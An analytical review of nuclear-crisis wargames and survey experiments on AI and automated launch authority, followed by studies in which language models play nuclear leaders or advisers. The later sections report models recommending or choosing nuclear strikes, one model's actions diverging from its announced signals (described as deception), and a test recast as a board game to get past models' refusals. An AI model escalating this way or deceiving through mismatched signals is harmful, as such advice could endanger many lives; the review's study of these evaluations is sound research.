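The largest relevant series of human games concerns cyberattacks rather than AI. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power. Each team faced two crises with an equally strong neighbor, which stirs up a revolt in a disputed region in the first and invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces in the second. Teams had about three hours for both crises and chose from 16 actions.

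The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear missiles. They told some teams that the neighbor had such a weapon against them.

| Team's situation | Went on nuclear alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Had the cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
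| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In these games, vulnerability mostly made people cautious, partly because players doubted that their own nuclear forces would work. Many strategists had expected vulnerable states to strike first for fear of losing their weapons. Confidence was more dangerous than vulnerability. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, and teams often combined it with air strikes or raids on the neighbor's nuclear forces. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

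The percentages imply that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, all nine would come from that half about one time in 700. The difference in first-crisis alerts is less convincing because, with roughly 29 teams in each row, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

Worryingly, vulnerability did lead some teams to give launch authority to lower commanders or automate it, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorized local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbor had attacked only the team's command system.

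AI that located submarines or mobile launchers would resemble the cyber weapon in that it would seem to offer a way to disarm an opponent. By analogy, a state with such a tracking system may be more likely to attack, and its opponent may be more likely to automate. The analogy is imperfect, because players liked the cyber weapon partly for being covert, and sinking a submarine is not a covert act.

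### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. The rival escalated according to a fixed script.

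Players who knew about the rival's AI and players who did not showed no significant difference in how they handled the early crisis or rated the risk of nuclear escalation. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, those who knew about the AI retaliated in a limited way. Those who did not know chose a significantly stronger conventional response, hoping it would make up for what they didn't know and persuade the rival to stop.

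Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game cannot support CSIS's argument that their similar handling of the early crisis is evidence against AI being inherently escalatory. CSIS suggests adding a rival without AI in future games. The sample was also very small. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger, which would be a very large effect. Players also discussed their choices in the same room, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group.

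Uncertainty made players bolder in the CSIS games and more cautious in those of Schneider and colleagues, possibly because they were uncertain about different things. A team that doubts its own nuclear weapons has reason to avoid a fight, while a player who cannot predict how an opponent's systems will behave may want to test them. If this explanation is right, secrecy about military AI could be stabilizing or destabilizing, depending on whose systems are in doubt.

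### How readily people follow a machine

Neither set of games measured how often players caught a machine's mistakes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of reliance on machines in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, saw advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

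One implication is that a short introduction to AI might make an officer more prone to automation bias than no training at all. The experiment does not prove this, because the researchers did not assign participants to learn more or less about AI, and people who know more about it differ in other ways. The participants were also ordinary adults doing an online task, not warning officers.

The results also differ from Horowitz's model, in which overtrust comes before distrust. But the experiment compared different people at one time, while his model describes how one organization changes over years, so testing it would require measuring the same organization repeatedly.

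### Why a state might automate a nuclear threat

A government might automate the launch itself so that others believe its threats. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from the old problem that an opponent that can retaliate may not believe a state's threat of nuclear attack, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal.

The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A computer programmed to launch when it detects a certain attack will do so regardless of the consequences, so a leader who switches it on gives up much of the ability to back down. Leaders still choose whether to build and activate the system, and they may be able to override it.

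A few symbols show what this does to an opponent's calculation. Let p be the chance of a nuclear launch if the opponent crosses the red line, and q the chance of a launch if it does not. Let D be the harm from a launch and G the gain from crossing. The opponent should back down when:

(p − q) × D > G

Automation raises the probability that a threat is carried out if the opponent defies it (p), because a leader can no longer lose his nerve. It may also raise the probability of an attack even if the opponent complies (q), because sensors and software make mistakes. The opponent's reason to comply depends only on the difference between p and q. If the machine might well fire by accident anyway, complying makes the opponent little safer.

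The total risk of a launch is a × p + (1 − a) × q, where a is the chance that the opponent crosses the line, p is the risk of a launch if it does, and q is the risk if it doesn't. Suppose that under human control a is 50 percent, p is 10 percent and q is 1 percent. The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 5.5 percent. Suppose also that automation raises p to 60 percent and q to 5 percent, but frightens the opponent enough to lower a to 20 percent. Deterrence is much stronger, but the total risk rises to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 percent. With these invented values, automation would reduce the total risk only if the opponent crossed the line less than 1 percent of the time.

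The accident risk depends heavily on what triggers the launch. The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system that responded to conventional missiles or aircraft would have far more chances for a false alarm.

### What the survey experiments found

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO ally, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version he would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order.

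The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. Automation added 12.3 percentage points to their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, and more than 13 points to their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line from 10.9 to 20 percent.

In February 2024 the researchers repeated the study with about 1,060 people. They removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

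A third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the UK Parliament. Each MP considered both versions, as well as an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear use. These are their average answers, from Schwartz and Horowitz:

| | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
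| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, or roughly ten people out of 117. On the full scale, the effect was only 0.18 points. Making Putin's nuclear threat explicit had about twice that effect.

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, which is a problem for the commitment theory. Based on their average answers, p − q was 12.2 points when Putin decided and 10.9 points under automation. Among the public in the first study, p and q rose by similar amounts. By the simple calculation, then, neither group had more reason to back down under automation, yet both became somewhat more willing to.

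Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and wanted to avoid the worst case. They also suggest that MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either one.

The researchers also expected automation to harden British attitudes, for example by raising support for military spending. Such a backlash might discourage a government from automating. In the first study, however, automation had no significant effect of this kind compared with a threat under Putin's control.

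### Objections to the automated-threat argument

Many specialists doubt that leaders would give up control of nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls fully autonomous nuclear systems "not terribly likely". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

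Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that most leaders would refuse to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They think a leader might still do it if he feared being killed in a first strike, expected a very fast conventional defeat, or was already losing a war. ChinaTalk likewise says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The historical precedent, Perimeter, was only partly automated, since in most accounts an officer still had to decide whether to launch.

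A more serious difficulty is proving that the system exists. A government would not show its opponent the source code, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to pretend to have automated. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat may work even if the opponent only thinks automation is possible, and that public statements or intercepted messages could make the claim more believable.

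That is reasonable, but the effect would probably be smaller. If it shrank in proportion to belief, MPs who saw a one-in-three chance that the system was real would move by three points instead of nine. A survey of 117 people would be unlikely to detect a change that small. A follow-up could test this by varying how confident the intelligence agencies are.

The studies give moderate evidence that automating a threat can make people more willing to back down, and weaker evidence that it does so by making the threat more believable. They do not show that a government facing a real ultimatum would give in. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO governments wargame their responses to automated threats, which would at least show how teams react after debating what to do.

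### Who plays, and for what stakes

Members of the public and politicians often respond to experiments in similar ways. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired results, over 98 percent of which had the same direction in both groups. Nuclear questions may be an exception, since a majority of the public in both surveys believed Putin would carry out an explicit threat, while MPs on average put the chance at about 40 percent.

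No published experiment has had presidents and their actual advisers as subjects, though researchers sometimes reach people close to power. Smetana and Vranka, for example, surveyed UK parliamentarians and American and British government employees on whether public opinion influences decision-makers' views of nuclear use. In the cyber games, 71 percent of players were American and only 16 percent identified themselves as nuclear experts, so it is doubtful that the results apply to a cabinet in Islamabad or Beijing.

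Teams can restrain individual members. One player in the cyber games reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A survey of individuals would have recorded that player's view but not how teammates blocked it.

The lack of real stakes could bias results either way. Players might use nuclear weapons more readily because nobody will die, or less readily because they don't want to look reckless in front of their peers. Schelling recalled that players could become so absorbed that a game felt real, but even those players did not face the consequences of a nuclear war. The 21 percent rate of nuclear use is therefore not a reliable forecast. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is more trustworthy, provided the artificial setting affected both about equally.

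The scenario can affect teams' decisions more than the technology does. In the cyber games, the share of teams on nuclear alert rose from 33 percent in the first crisis to 81 percent in the second. This 48-percentage-point increase is about four times the difference the cyber weapon made in the first crisis. Schneider and colleagues made the weapon more powerful than any they thought likely to exist, so that a null result would be convincing. As a result, the effects they did find are harder to apply to weaker weapons.

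### Results that stay unpublished

Governments can choose which exercises to disclose. The Biden administration ran simulations of how to respond if Russia used nuclear weapons over Ukraine. The public knows about one of them, in which Moscow demanded an end to all Western military aid, because the New York Times reported on it. Readers cannot tell from a one-sentence description of the scenario what the players decided or whether other players would have decided the same.

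Suppose a military runs 20 exercises with AI support, and the software helps in ten and causes dangerous confusion in the other ten. If the military publishes eight of the successes and two of the failures, outsiders will see an 80 percent success rate when the true rate is 50 percent. Secrecy might also hide good results, for instance if publishing a success would reveal how the software works.

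Academic research has a milder version of this problem because surprising results are easier to publish. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions before collecting data and reported those that failed, which makes their positive findings more believable. Organizers of an official series could similarly announce each exercise and its main measure in advance, even if they kept the details secret.

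### A series that could reveal a trend

The findings so far do not form a trend. The games and surveys since 2019 differ in scenarios, players and questions, and most do not compare people with and without AI. If the next game ends in more nuclear use than the last, the reason could be AI, worse international relations or a more frightening scenario.

War on the Rocks has called for more wargames that include AI systems, are designed like scientific experiments, and are run at scale. Some researchers now have language models play the leaders, but measuring how people's trust in AI changes requires human players. Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that any destabilizing effect may fade as users gain experience, which is a reason to repeat the measurement.

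A useful series would have these features:

- **The same crisis each year.** Organizers would change names and maps so that players could not prepare, but keep the sequence of events. In some years they would run an old and a new version side by side to check that they were equally hard.
- **The same kind of players.** Each year they would recruit new people from the same pool, with fixed shares of military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts, and ideally from several nuclear-armed states.
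- **Three randomly assigned conditions.** Some teams would have no AI, some would have software that never changes from year to year, and some would have the best current software.
- **Planted errors.** All teams would receive the same sensor reports, including false alarms and genuine attacks. The software would be right about most of them and wrong about a few.
- **Full publication.** The organizers would commit in advance to publish every year's results.

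Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that designers can add hypothetical AI capabilities to a ground-combat game by bringing operators and engineers together. Engineers could similarly keep the software in a nuclear game realistic.

Keeping some teams' software unchanged lets organizers distinguish changes in people from changes in technology. If teams using it catch fewer errors each year while teams without AI do as well as before, people are probably trusting AI too much. If teams with current software begin to outperform those with the old version, the technology has improved. Organizers would also have to track the teams without AI, because if people lose the habit of working unaided, AI will seem more helpful only because those teams have got worse.

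Nuclear use is too rare to be the main measure. To detect a doubling from 9 to 18 percent of teams with 80 percent probability would take about 220 teams per condition, or some 1,100 players at five per team. The share of misleading reports that a team recognizes would be more practical. Suppose this share varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the organizers want to detect a 15-point effect of AI. They need:

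n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/15)² ≈ 28 teams per condition

Three conditions would then require 84 teams, or about 420 players, each year. That would be expensive but possible, since Schneider and colleagues recruited 580 people over about two years.

The results would suggest that AI is stabilizing if teams with AI recognized more of the misleading reports, still responded to genuine attacks, and went on alert or delegated launch authority no more often than teams without it. They would suggest the opposite if teams with AI decided faster but caught fewer errors, or if more of them automated retaliation. Faster decisions alone would be ambiguous, because a team might use the time it saved to call the other side.

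Publication has been slow. Schneider and colleagues held one session in August 2019 and published in August 2023. The MPs answered in October 2024, the first paper with their results is dated May 2025, and the journal article appeared in January 2026. A yearly series with results published within three months could reveal a large effect of new software within 15 months of its becoming available.

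A trend would take longer to establish. To tell whether the effect of AI has changed by 15 points, the organizers would have to compare two differences, which doubles the number of teams they need to 56 per condition. At 28 a year, they would have to combine two years of results at the start and compare them with two later years, so detecting a gradual change would take about four years. The effect of a particular program could be measured much sooner, because a military could test the software on its own officers before installing it in a warning center.

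## Nuclear crises simulated with language models

A yearly series of games with human players would need hundreds of people. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play the same crisis thousands of times at much lower cost. Researchers have begun to have them play national leaders or leaders' advisers. These simulations measure how the models behave, so they matter for nuclear risk only if real leaders, or the staffs who brief them, take advice from such models. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone in a nuclear chain of command does so yet.

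### How a simulation runs

The researcher gives the model a written prompt that assigns it a role, describes the crisis and lists the permitted actions. The actions usually form an escalation ladder, from concessions through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attack. The model replies with a choice and a written explanation. In a game with several turns, a program works out the consequences, adds them to the prompt and sends it back to the model for the next move. The researcher then records how often the model chose a nuclear action, or the highest step it reached. In simpler studies, the model answers only one question per crisis.

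In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, one of two early studies from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

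In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis game. They concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) overstates this finding by describing the models as "significantly more aggressive". The US-China game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are quicker than experts to use nuclear weapons.

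### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides resembled the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

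Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The program revealed both sides' actions at the same time. Payne numbered the 30 possible actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models received only descriptions in words. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

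Payne separated signals from actions, so he could measure how reliably each model did what it announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but on the middle steps they went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Payne calls Claude's pattern deliberate deception. The mismatch between Claude's signals and actions is well measured, but the evidence that it intended to deceive is its own written reasoning, which may not be what produced its choices.

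The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear step, including mere signaling, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Its highest step in a game was typically 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) with a deadline, compared with 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without one. It won six of its eight games with deadlines and lost all four open-ended games against other models.

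The deadline may not be the whole reason, because the scenarios differed too. In one of the deadline scenarios the opponent was about to launch a nuclear first strike, and in another it was trying to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two influences. Two details favor the deadline explanation. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline scenario about mining rights, and Payne says it de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

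### What the 95 percent counts

Payne reports two different results as 95 percent, or 20 of 21 games. The first is the share of games in which both sides signaled with nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering them. The second is the share in which at least one side reached step 450, a tactical nuclear strike, or higher. The exception to the second result was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signaling.

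Reports of the study have confused the two meanings. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first, but the article quotes Payne using the second. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, states that at least one side signaled in 95 percent of games, but the paper reports that this happened in all of them. AI Frontiers reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95 percent of the time. It also says that a New York Post headline was accurate in describing the models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but Payne's study cannot support that comparison because it had no human players.

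Press reports of nuclear use in 95 percent of games have a basis in the paper, but the figure probably overstates actual use because it includes steps 850 and 950, which are only threats. Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in them, the total would fall to 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

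Accidents may also have inflated the figure, because the totals count the step a side reached rather than the one it chose. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing steps 950 and 725. Only one side in the tournament, played by Gemini, chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. An accident could also have turned a threat at step 350 into a strike at step 450.

A game counts if either side reaches step 450 or higher. When each side is counted separately, Claude reached that level in 12 of its 14 games, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine, for a total of 32 out of 42, or 76 percent.

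Twenty-one games are also too few for a precise estimate. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the rate p at which 20 or more such games would occur by chance only 2.5 percent of the time:

21p²⁰(1 − p) + p²¹ = 0.025

The solution, p ≈ 0.76, is the lower end of the interval, and a similar calculation puts the upper end at 99.9 percent. The interval assumes 21 independent games, but the same three models played all of them, in only seven scenarios. Repeating a pairing adds less information than a game with a new model would, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. The interval also does not apply to other models or other crises.

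The evidence on whether nuclear threats worked is also thin. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at step 450 or higher, the paper reports a rate of 18 percent in its text but 14 percent (four of 28) in a table. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), an essay about the study, gives the 25 percent figure for tactical nuclear use, which does not match the paper. All these rates are low, but the 14 percent rate is based on only four de-escalations.

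### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked single questions about many crises, rather than following a few crises for many turns as Payne's games did. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

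The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, with the answer choices in random order, and collected 380,560 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

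How readily a model escalated did not predict its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time. A developer therefore could not show that a model is generally cautious by testing it only on crises.

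Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often answered the same question differently. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked the same question twice could therefore get different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

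The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. These differences may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice. In a sample of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

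The fixed list of answers limits what the benchmark can measure. With "None of the above" added to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms-control responses. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not allow. The benchmark also lacks a baseline of answers from human experts, so nobody can say whether a 20 percent rate of nuclear threats is high.

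### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt changes whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. The model advised Alpha, the only nuclear power in a contest with Beta for an invented resource. Nine rounds were already fixed, and the model chose the last move. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the game, and Beta could not retaliate. Alpha was losing badly in one version, tied in another and winning easily in the third. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

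Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. These are the launch rates for six of the nine models, in English and then in Japanese:

| Model | Alpha losing badly | Tied | Alpha winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
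| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 97% | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The other three models, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched at least 83 percent of the time in every version and language. Using Japanese changed the results only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. A model with no launches in 30 runs might still launch in others, since a model that launches 9 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of producing that result.

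Using other languages sometimes raised the launch rate. When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in all the French and Portuguese runs, compared with 53 percent of the English ones. In the tied version, Claude Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of the Portuguese runs. Tests in English alone would not have shown either the lower or the higher launch rates in other languages.

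A follow-up experiment indicated that the language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the version in which Alpha was winning easily and told it which language to reason in:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

This answers one objection, that Claude Opus had translated the prompts and might have changed their tone, because the drop from 93 to 37 percent occurred with the same English scenario. But in the main experiment, Sonnet launched only 40 percent of the time on this English prompt. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised that to 93 percent, although the crisis was the same. Results from such tests can therefore depend heavily on instructions unrelated to the crisis.

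Touchent suggests that Japanese text about the atomic bombings connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. Sonnet used more moral vocabulary when reasoning in Japanese than in English, but "Hiroshima" appeared only once in Japanese across the 8,646 explanations he collected. The idea is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data to test it.

The study provides little evidence about deterrence itself because Beta cannot retaliate. The game instead measures whether a model will refuse an easy win on moral or other grounds. Touchent also presented the scenario as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

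### No trend across generations

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much the design of a test matters:

| Test | Situation | Measure | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Two nuclear powers, up to 40 turns | Reached step 450 or higher during the game | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Two nuclear powers, 12 to 20 turns | The same | 8 of 8 |
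| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear-armed state, one question | Recommended nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Only one nuclear power, last move | Launched | 93–100% of answers |

The rates differ partly because one study counted games and the others counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48 percent of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98³²). At about 9 percent per decision, 95 percent of games would. But the difference in counting cannot explain why one model launched almost every time in one single-question test and almost never recommended nuclear use in another.

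Someone who ignored these differences between the tests could easily see a trend that isn't there. Claude Sonnet 4 reached step 450 or higher with 12 of the 14 sides it played in Payne's tournament, counting both sides of its game against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in up to 97 percent of Touchent's English runs. In sequence, these results look as if Anthropic fixed a problem and then reintroduced it. But GPT-5.2's results varied just as much across the tests without any change of version, so the differences between the tests are enough to explain the variation.

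Payne sees the same differences in style between the models in his nuclear games as in an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. In that study, based on about 32,000 decisions in a simpler game of cooperation and betrayal, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. The other studies do not support this continuity. GPT-5.2 was the restrained player in Payne's open-ended games, but in Touchent's main experiment GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time in every language when Alpha was winning easily, while no Claude model exceeded 40 percent. Gemini, Payne's most erratic player, gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark, though that was a different Gemini model.

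The models also change quickly. Touchent ran his experiments on March 1, 2026, less than two weeks after the date on Payne's paper, and used a version of Claude Sonnet two releases newer than Payne's. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.2, the tested versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with newer models. Nobody has tested successive generations in the same nuclear crises under the same conditions, so the published results cannot show whether models are becoming more or less likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

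### What the games measure

Panda and Reddie argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. A wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, but games played only by models provide data about models. This is a sound objection to using Payne's results to predict how a war between states would unfold.

The rules and prompts also encourage models to escalate. In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher step gained territory, so a side that made a concession was almost certain to lose some. A player trying to win would therefore rarely have had a reason to choose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, though Payne finds it alarming that no model ever did. The prompt for the first-strike scenario, the one in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Touchent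 told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win.

Rules can also determine how games end. About nine in ten of Payne's games ended with one side far enough ahead to win outright. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defense research institute, describes AI simulations that rarely produced decisive victories and usually ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining amid severe damage.

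But the rules cannot explain why models behaved differently in the same game. In one alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to threats against cities by the end of their 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Such games are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike.

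Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials' private doubts rarely appear online. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

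They are less convincing when they say Payne's paper suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models escalate. In this training method, human raters reward answers they consider helpful and harmless. Payne hypothesizes nearly the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained by default and that deadlines could overcome the restraint.

The main reply to the critique, which Payne makes in his essay, is that models used for advice may carry the same tendencies. Jensen and colleagues note that models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if people make every decision. The origin of a tendency doesn't matter here, because a model that learned from Cold War books to favor threats would still favor them in its advice.

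That reply justifies testing the models but does not make the published rates a forecast. A real advisory system would have its own instructions, secret documents and perhaps extra training, and Jensen and colleagues say that each system needs its own evaluation. A leader might also reject the advice. Suppose a new model recommends a nuclear strike in ten percentage points more crises than the old one. If leaders consult it in half of all crises, and one in 20 of its strike recommendations leads to a launch that would not otherwise have happened, the chance of a launch in a crisis rises by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points. The one-half and the one in 20 are guesses, and automation bias could make the second much larger.

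### A series that could be compared over time

To find a trend, researchers would have to test every major new model on the same scenarios, with the same rules and settings. They should also rerun at least one old model each time, because a shift in its results would show that something in the test has changed. The best choice is a model whose files anyone can download and keep, since companies can change their online models without announcing it.

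Some scenarios should stay secret because future models may train on published ones, and a developer could tune a model to give reassuring answers to them. Jensen and colleagues published theirs so that others could repeat the work. If a new model responded much more cautiously to the published scenarios than to the secret ones, training on the published scenarios would probably explain the difference.

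Within each scenario, the organizers would vary the wording, the language, the country advised, the order of the options and whether there is a deadline. The range of results is as important to report as the average, because a model that recommends a strike in 5 percent of cases under every wording is easier to guard against than one whose rate varies between zero and 40 percent.

They would also need many repetitions to find rare but dangerous answers. If a model recommends nuclear use in 2 percent of its answers to a given prompt, five runs have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 150 runs.

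The human baseline would be the most expensive part. Experts from several nuclear-armed states would answer the same questions under the same time limits, some of them with a model's advice. Because experts disagree, a handful would not be enough. The comparison would show whether models are more aggressive than the people they might advise, and whether the models' advice changes those people's choices.

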